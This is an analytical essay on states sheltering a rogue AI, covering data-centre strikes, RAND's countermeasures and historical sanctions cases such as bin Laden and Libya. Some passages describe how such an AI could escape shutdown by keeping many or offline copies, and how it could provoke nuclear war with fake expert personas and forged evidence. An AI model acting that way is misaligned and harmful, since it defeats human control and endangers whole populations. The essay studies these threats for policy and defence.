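Iran still has a lot to protect. Its government has survived, no foreign army occupies the country, and its 90 million people depend on power stations, ports and water supplies. Its enemies have so far spared some targets, partly to avoid turning the population against them or shocking the oil market. They might show less restraint if they thought an AI on Iranian soil was about to attack their own power grids.

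An AI that helped Iran rebuild its air defences might reduce the damage from the next attack, but only if the new equipment was ready by then. Radars and missiles take time to build, even from excellent designs.

### Why destroying a data centre may not end the threat

Data centres have already become targets. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third commercial site, in Bahrain, was also hit, according to the newsletter X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026). Jason Rathje, a former Pentagon official, concluded from the attacks that one strike can cripple a system that depends on a single data centre, as reported in AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate*. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that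 armed forces will draw up target lists of data centres, as they did with airfields and missile silos during the Cold War.

A rogue AI need not depend on one building. If attackers have a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others, they have a 59 per cent chance of destroying all the copies when there are five, but only a 12 per cent chance when there are twenty. Some copies might be stored on disks in a drawer, where they would use no electricity and no satellite could find them.

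Stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them, so a strike could still greatly reduce what the AI can do. If the host had spent years collecting chips that it couldn't easily replace, the AI might shrink from hundreds of running copies to a few on rented servers. That could give investigators time to find the remaining copies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests this opportunity may not last, because better software and hardware will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for advancing AI.

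If other governments expect a strike to achieve little, they have less reason to risk a war, and r falls. But if they believe the AI hasn't copied itself yet, they have a strong reason to attack immediately, perhaps before asking the host to shut it down. Worse for the host, a government determined to find every copy might decide it had to invade, because only people on the ground could search the host's offices and military bases for hidden disks.

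### RAND's options for an AI that has spread around the world

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread widely and threatened human survival or the American government. He left out missile strikes on data centres because they would be hard to carry out globally. None of the three options he studied looked reliable, and all could harm people far from the host.

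| Option | How it would work | Harm to bystanders | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions high above the Earth damage electronics and power lines | Long power cuts, and possibly nuclear war | Buildings shield computers |
| Internet shutdown | Governments disable routing, address servers or cables | Disruption to banking, emergency services and industry | The AI finds other routes |
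| Specialised AI tools | Programs compete with the AI for computers or delete it | Damage to other people's machines, and a possible second loss of control | The AI outfights them |

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. At its peak, it would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and data centres often have thick walls. The power grid is more exposed because its cables are long, so hospitals and water pumps might fail while the AI's processors survived.

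Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take one or two to cover North Korea, about 16 for Iran and about 170 for Russia. A weaker pulse would reach more than a million square kilometres, so an explosion over Pyongyang would also affect South Korea and north-eastern China. Vermeer warns that an explosion would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack to any nuclear power watching. He thinks cutting the power to a data centre or a region would probably be better if the AI's location is known.

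Shutting down the internet would stop the AI from spreading or coordinating its copies, but would not destroy any of them. The easiest method might be to disable the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would fail after about a day, as stored addresses expired. People would then lose access to most websites, but an AI that had kept a list of the numerical addresses could still use the internet.

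Physically disconnecting the global internet would be harder, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and about 600 undersea cables. However, disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Closing only North Korea's two internet links would be far simpler and would leave other countries connected, but it would not stop any copies of the AI outside North Korea.

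The third option would use more specialised AI against the rogue one. One type, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. This hunter could run on entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computers it could get. But the safeguards that kept the hunter under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and without them governments could end up with two rogue AIs. A state that gave the original rogue AI a protected data centre would also remove much of the hunter's advantage.

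### Mistaking the AI's actions for the host's

A host could also be attacked for something it had not done. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) applies an old idea from nuclear strategy to AI that supports itself. In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two nuclear states into fighting each other. Strategists usually imagined that third party as a smaller country or a terrorist group. Panda, who writes about nuclear policy, thinks an AI could also provoke such a war, even without access to a nuclear weapon.

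In one of his examples, an AI poses online as an independent expert on a country's missiles and builds a perfect record. During a crisis it publishes false evidence that the country has moved warheads to a forward base, and the other side's analysts believe it. In others, the AI pays militias to start fighting on a disputed border or sends false messages between governments. The AI might do this only to distract two governments that were trying to restrict the computers it relied on, rather than to cause a war.

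Panda adds that a government that detects the AI during a crisis may still believe that an adversary controls it. He does not discuss hosting, but hosting would make this mistake much easier. Investigators would trace an attack to a building guarded by the host's police, and they would expect to find this whether the government had ordered the attack or the AI had acted alone. The host would have to prove that it gave no order, and its enemies would have little reason to believe it.

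*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept it. An AI trying to deceive those forces could be more persuasive than this ordinary tool.

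This danger is greatest for Russia and North Korea, the two states that nuclear weapons otherwise protect best. If the United States thought Russia was using an AI to disable American early-warning systems, it might prepare for a nuclear attack, and Russia might respond by preparing to strike first. A host could lower the risk by telling its rivals in advance which machines it did not control, but it would have to admit that it was sheltering the AI.

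## What heavily sanctioned states have done under threat of more punishment

If heavily sanctioned states had nothing left to lose, they would ignore further threats. The table lists eight well-known cases that test this. In two of them a government sheltered a wanted man, which is the closest precedent for sheltering a rogue AI.

| Case | Sanctions in force | Demand | Threat | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
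| Sudan, 1996 | US terrorism listing, UN limits on its diplomats | Hand over three suspected assassins and stop sheltering militants | Tighter UN sanctions | Made Osama bin Laden leave but did not hand over the suspects |
| Taliban, 1998–2001 | UN flight ban and asset freeze from 1999, arms embargo from 2000 | Hand over bin Laden | More sanctions, later invasion | Refused and lost power |
| Libya, 1999 | UN bans on flights, arms and some oil equipment | Surrender two bombing suspects | Continued sanctions | Surrendered them |
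| Libya, 2003 | US embargo | Give up nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | Continued embargo, possible attack | Gave them up |
| North Korea, since 2017 | UN bans on most exports, US embargo | Stop nuclear tests | More UN sanctions, Chinese retaliation | Has not tested since September 2017 |
| Russia, 2022 | Wide Western sanctions | Don't use nuclear weapons in Ukraine | American retaliation, loss of Chinese and Indian support | Did not use them |
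| North Korea, 2024 | As above | Keep troops out of Russia's war | More sanctions, South Korean arms for Ukraine | Sent troops, then sent more |
| Iran, 2021–2025 | US "maximum pressure" sanctions | Stop enriching uranium to 60 per cent | Return of UN sanctions, attack | Continued until the 2025 strikes |

### Sudan expels bin Laden

Osama bin Laden, the Saudi founder of al-Qaeda, moved to Sudan in the early 1990s. The United States listed Sudan as a sponsor of terrorism in 1993. In 1996 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions because Sudan had not handed over three men suspected of trying to kill Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak.

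Sudan responded quickly, and in February 1996 its officials began asking the Americans what they could do to ease the pressure, according to *Staff Statement No. 5* of the 9/11 Commission, the US inquiry into al-Qaeda's 2001 attacks. Washington gave them eight demands. Only one concerned bin Laden, and it was for information on his contacts, though American officials also wanted him out of the country. Sudan offered to send him to Saudi Arabia, which refused to take him. In May he flew to Afghanistan, and about two days later Sudan told Washington he had left.

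Former Sudanese officials say they offered to hand Osama bin Laden to the United States. The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* found no credible evidence of this and notes that no American court had indicted him at the time.

Sudan expelled bin Laden partly because it still had a lot to lose. The UN measures then in force restricted only its diplomats, and the United States had not yet banned most trade. A US terrorism report reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *State-Sponsored Terrorism* links the expulsion to three Security Council resolutions, but the Council adopted the third in August, after bin Laden had left. Sudan was reacting more to the prospect of worse sanctions than to the ones already in force.

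Sudan gained little by expelling bin Laden. He warned his hosts that it would not solve their problems with the Americans, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *New Secrets Revealed about Bin Laden's Years in Sudan*. Washington imposed broad economic sanctions a year later. In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Khartoum that Washington linked to bin Laden and chemical weapons. A government deciding whether to give up a rogue AI could reasonably ask whether it would be treated any better.

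### The Taliban keep him

The Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan from 1996, did not invite bin Laden. Strick van Linschoten and Kuehn (2011), in *Separating the Taliban from al-Qaeda*, explain that he first stayed with commanders he knew in the city of Jalalabad. The Taliban became his hosts when they captured the city in September 1996. Similarly, a government could find a rogue AI on servers in its territory and decide to leave it running.

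Bin Laden spent large sums helping the Taliban, and their leader, Mullah Omar, valued his connections in the wider Muslim world. But bin Laden often disobeyed Omar's direct orders. Only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had recognized the Taliban government, and other Taliban leaders thought the attention bin Laden attracted was the main obstacle to recognition by other countries.

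In the summer of 1998 Omar promised Saudi Arabia's intelligence chief that bin Laden would go. When he broke the promise in September, the Saudis cut off official aid and recalled their diplomats. American officials warned that if bin Laden stayed and attacked again, the United States might attack the Taliban. *Face to Face With the Taliban*, in the Los Angeles Times, is one official's account of delivering such a warning in person. For a time, American intelligence reported arguments within the Taliban about whether bin Laden could stay.

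The UN sanctions that followed, in October 1999, were to end once the Taliban handed bin Laden over, so Omar could get relief without settling every other dispute. Late that year his ministers voted unanimously to keep bin Laden. An arms embargo in December 2000 had no visible effect either.

The 9/11 Commission's two explanations are that Omar cared little about foreign trade and that Pakistan kept supplying military aid. President Clinton had suggested that Pakistan press the Taliban by using its control over their oil supplies and access to the port of Karachi, but Pakistan never threatened to cut off its help. In the decision rule, S was small and T was close to zero.

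### Whether Omar expected an invasion

Before September 2001, Omar had good reason to think an invasion unlikely. The United States had answered the embassy bombings with cruise missiles and sent no troops. On 10 September 2001 senior American officials agreed on a plan that began with sending another envoy. If that failed, they would increase the pressure and help Afghans attack al-Qaeda. Only after that would they try to overthrow the Taliban. One official expected the process to take about three years.

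The next day al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Omar had less than four weeks to reconsider before the bombing began on 7 October. According to Strick van Linschoten and Kuehn, Pakistani security officials assured him that the Americans would again respond in a limited way, and bin Laden swore he had not been involved. A group of Taliban leaders asked Omar to consider handing bin Laden over, but he refused.

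Some evidence suggests that Omar would have accepted a war. He considered protecting a guest a religious and cultural duty, and believed that giving in would ruin the Taliban's standing among Muslims. According to cables collected by the National Security Archive, the Taliban had also told American diplomats that they would be overthrown if they extradited bin Laden. In the same period, however, they claimed that most Afghans opposed bin Laden's presence. In a radio speech on 1 October, reported by PBS (2001), Omar told American leaders to "think and think again" and reminded them of the Soviet Union's failure in Afghanistan.

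Mullah Omar probably misjudged both the chance of an invasion and how quickly it would succeed. But his reasons for refusing to hand over Osama bin Laden were strong enough that a better estimate might not have changed his mind. The Taliban returned to power in 2021, eight years after Omar's death.

Other Taliban leaders might have chosen differently. In a memoir excerpt in Defense One (2015), an American intelligence officer recalls trying to persuade a Taliban commander in 2001 that the leadership council should overrule Omar and give up bin Laden to stay in power. The officer thought the attempt was worth making but unlikely to succeed, and the council did neither.

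The Taliban lost power because of an attack that their guest, Osama bin Laden, apparently didn't tell them about. A state hosting a rogue AI whose plans it can't see would run the same risk. It may correctly judge that its enemies won't attack over the AI's presence, and still find itself at war after the AI's first serious attack. But few rulers would feel a religious duty to protect an AI, so its host may be less stubborn than the Taliban were in refusing to hand over bin Laden.

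### Libya surrenders the Lockerbie suspects

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The United States and Britain accused two Libyan intelligence agents and demanded that Libya surrender them. In 1992 the UN banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from the country. In 1993 it froze Libyan funds abroad and banned sales of some oil equipment to Libya, but it never banned Libyan oil exports.

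Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* shows that the country was in serious trouble in the 1990s. The economy grew by less than 1 per cent a year on average from 1992 to 1998. Gaddafi faced coup attempts, and fighting with Islamist groups killed about 600 people between 1995 and 1998. Sanctions were partly to blame, along with low oil prices and Gaddafi's own mismanagement.

Libya surrendered the suspects when support for the sanctions was weakening, rather than when the pain was worst, which suggests that the pain alone was not enough. African and Arab governments had already begun pressing for the sanctions to be removed. Libya had also been offered new terms. In August 1998 the United States and Britain accepted a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law, close to a compromise that Gaddafi had proposed in 1992. The Security Council also promised to suspend its sanctions as soon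 as the suspects arrived.

Gaddafi still feared that the trial was a step towards overthrowing him. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, wrote to assure him that Britain and the United States would not use the trial to undermine his government. The suspects, who were Libyan agents, arrived on 5 April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions as promised. That year Libya also expelled the Abu Nidal organisation, a Palestinian militant group it had been hosting.

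### The dispute over Libya's weapons programmes

On 19 December 2003 Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors. American forces had captured Saddam Hussein six days earlier. Vice-President Dick Cheney called Libya's decision one of the great by-products of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. But Martin Indyk, who had led secret talks with Libya for the Clinton administration, said Libya had offered to end the programmes in May 1999, nearly four years before the invasion of Iraq.

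Libya's conduct makes that early offer look doubtful. The country received parts for advanced uranium centrifuges in 2000, obtained a bomb design in late 2001 or early 2002, and tested centrifuges in 2002. The offer may have been insincere, or Gaddafi may have wanted more to bargain with. Nobody found out which, because the Clinton administration put Lockerbie first and didn't press him on weapons.

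The timing doesn't prove Cheney right either. British officials thought the Libyans were ready to make a deal by March 2003, nine months before Saddam's capture, though by then the invasion of Iraq was widely expected. In October, a few months into the detailed negotiations, the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge equipment to Libya, and Gaddafi could no longer pretend that he had little to give up.

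Jentleson and Whytock conclude that force mattered in Libya but was probably not the most important factor. The remaining US sanctions held back the Libyan economy, and the Americans and British repeatedly said they wanted a change of policy and promised to leave Gaddafi in power. They also matched each Libyan concession with some relief. In 2004 the United States lifted most of its remaining sanctions.

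Libya's case is good evidence against the claim that sanctioned governments ignore further pressure. It is much weaker evidence that threats alone would work, because the threats in 1999 and 2003 came with sanctions relief and assurances. Gaddafi's death in 2011 made such assurances harder to believe.

### North Korea stops testing nuclear bombs

As of early December 2026, North Korea had not tested a nuclear weapon since September 2017. Starr (2026), in *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017*, confirms that the pause still held in September 2026. The pause is not a commitment, and that same month North Korea rejected an international call to stop testing as a "grave political provocation", according to CNA's *North Korea rejects call to halt nuclear tests* (2026).

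North Korea's weapons programme is still growing. In late November Kim Jong Un called for more nuclear weapons, days after ignoring an offer to meet President Trump (PBS News, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons after ignoring Trump's overture*, 2026). Satellite images show a large new building going up beside the main reactor at Yongbyon (Zwirko, *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex*, 2026).

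Fear of new UN sanctions probably doesn't explain North Korea's pause in nuclear testing. In 2022 satellite images showed it restoring a tunnel at its test site, and American and South Korean officials expected a test that never came. Russia and China had vetoed new sanctions over its missile tests that May, so Kim could have tested a bomb as well if the Security Council had been his only worry.

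Concern about China's reaction may be why North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017. The test site is near the Chinese border, and the 2017 explosion shook buildings on the other side. Another test could lead China to hold back fuel or other supplies, though it has never said publicly that it would.

The pause in nuclear testing is consistent with Chinese influence but doesn't demonstrate it, because there are other possible explanations. Six tests may have given North Korea's engineers most of the data they needed, whereas a new missile has to fly before anyone can trust it. The mountain above the site may also be less suitable for testing than it was. Earthquakes there have increased markedly since 2017, according to Metcalfe in *North Korea's nuclear tests have turned this mountain into an earthquake hot spot*.

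### Russia's nuclear restraint in 2022

In the autumn of 2022, as Ukrainian forces retook territory around Kherson in the south, the United States began "preparing rigorously" for a Russian nuclear strike, officials told CNN's Jim Sciutto (*US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*). The officials were most worried about a smaller battlefield weapon. Russia was already under most of the sanctions it would face in the war's first year, so the threats that mattered were not about sanctions.

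According to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, American officials say the United States asked China and India to speak to Moscow. The officials also say that public statements by Xi Jinping and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, helped dissuade Putin from using nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said he thought the effort had succeeded, according to We Are The Mighty's *India and China may have prevented a nuclear attack on Ukraine*. A nuclear strike would also have endangered Russia's partnership with China, which has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Scobell, Stephenson and Singh argue in *What a Russian Nuclear Escalation Would Mean for China and India* that the international reaction alone might have forced Beijing to reconsider the partnership.

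However, Putin may never have intended a strike. American intelligence found that Russian officers had discussed using nuclear weapons but detected no unusual activity by Russia's nuclear forces, according to *CNN*, Babel's summary of Sciutto's reporting. *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* (Bugos, 2022) notes that American officials also disagreed about what the discussions meant. Online.ua's *Putin wanted to strike Ukraine with nuclear weapons* goes well beyond that intelligence by asserting that he intended to attack and that China stopped him.

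The timing doesn't clearly support the view that Chinese influence held Putin back either. Beijing said little when Putin first made his threats. Xi publicly opposed the use of nuclear weapons in early November, after the most alarming weeks had passed, though he could have warned Putin privately before that. Washington had already threatened "catastrophic consequences" in September. Russia had also begun calling up 300,000 reservists, which gave Putin another way to stop his army's retreat.

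CSIS's *The Long Shadow* raises a similar problem about NATO, which may have kept its troops out of Ukraine because of Russian nuclear threats or may never have meant to send any. If Putin never meant to use a nuclear weapon, then China's warning did not stop him from using one. The accounts that give China credit come mostly from American officials, who had asked for China's help and had reason to say that it worked. China's warning probably reinforced Putin's caution, but nobody outside the Kremlin can say by how much.

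### North Korean troops and Iranian uranium

North Korea's decision to send troops to Russia in late 2024 fits the nothing-to-lose argument best. The roughly 11,000 soldiers went mostly to the Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had captured. UN resolutions already banned arms deals and military training with North Korea. The United States and the EU responded by blacklisting several North Korean generals, and South Korea said it might send weapons to Ukraine but did not.

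None of this affected anything Kim valued. Russia was paying him, had signed a defence treaty with him that June and could veto any UN response. China did not visibly punish him. By June 2025 Britain estimated that more than 6,000 of his soldiers had been killed or wounded, and he then agreed to send Russia thousands of military builders and mine-clearers. This case suggests that he would host a rogue AI if doing so brought only blacklistings and condemnation.

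Iran's defiance was more cautious. The 2015 nuclear deal limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent, and Washington left the deal in 2018. In April 2021, days after an explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant that Iran blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching to 60 per cent. It had little reason to expect relief for stopping. The uranium gave it a bargaining chip and shortened the time it would need to make a bomb if it decided to.

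Iran still responded to what it might gain or lose. It did not enrich uranium to weapons grade, usually about 90 per cent, which would have greatly increased the risk of attack. From June 2023, while negotiating a prisoner exchange and access to $6 billion of its frozen money, it cut production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent from about 9 kilograms a month to 3. It returned to the earlier rate late that year, after the United States blocked the money again. The timing suggests that even limited relief affected Iran's behaviour, though war had also broken out in Gaza in October.

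Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 despite Iran's caution. Like Omar, Iran's leaders seem to have coped with sanctions but underestimated the risk of war.

### How much eight cases can show

One clear concession disproves the claim that heavily sanctioned states always ignore further threats, but eight cases are too few to show how often these states give way. If Sudan, both Libyan decisions and the two cases of nuclear restraint all count as giving way, there were concessions in five of the eight cases. Even if the eight were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 91 per cent. If the two cases of restraint had other causes, only three of the eight were concessions, and the range becomes 9 to 76 per cent.

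These cases are in the table because they are famous, so they are not a random sample. A government that quietly turned a fugitive away after a private warning would rarely become famous, so the table probably leaves out some successful threats, as Drezner's work implies. It may also leave out some failures, because a government that secretly shelters someone and is never caught doesn't appear in the record.

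The states that made concessions also had more to lose. Sudan had not yet faced a broad embargo, and Libya could still sell its oil. North Korea today is under much tighter sanctions than either was, so its 2024 decision is a better guide than Libya's 1999 decision to how it would respond to more sanctions, though neither involved a threat to North Korea's supplies from China.

Giving up an AI is also harder to verify than giving up a person. When Libya surrendered two suspects, other countries could see them arrive in the Netherlands. A host that switched off a rogue AI could keep a hidden copy and start it again after the sanctions ended.

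Even a person can be hard to capture in another country. In January 1996 the United States asked Qatar, a friendly government, for help in arresting Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who later became a principal planner of the 11 September attacks. Qatari officials first said they had him under surveillance and then that he had disappeared. The 9/11 Commission could not establish whether someone had warned him. An AI could leave within hours by copying itself, and its host might not know where it had gone.

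It can also be hard to prove that a government is responsible. A truck bomb killed 19 Americans at the Khobar Towers housing complex in Saudi Arabia in June 1996. American prosecutors took five years to bring charges and named no Iranian official, although the FBI's director believed Iran's government was responsible. Madeleine Albright, secretary of state from January 1997, later told the 9/11 Commission that the involvement of individual officials would not prove that the Iranian government as a whole was to blame. A government hosting a rogue AI could likewise say that a few officers had protected it without the government's knowledge.

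An AI should be easier to give up quietly than bin Laden was. Omar feared losing the respect of other Muslims if he gave up bin Laden, and the Taliban said that extraditing him could bring them down. Few people outside a host's government would know that the AI existed, so a ruler could have it shut down without public humiliation if his enemies also kept quiet.
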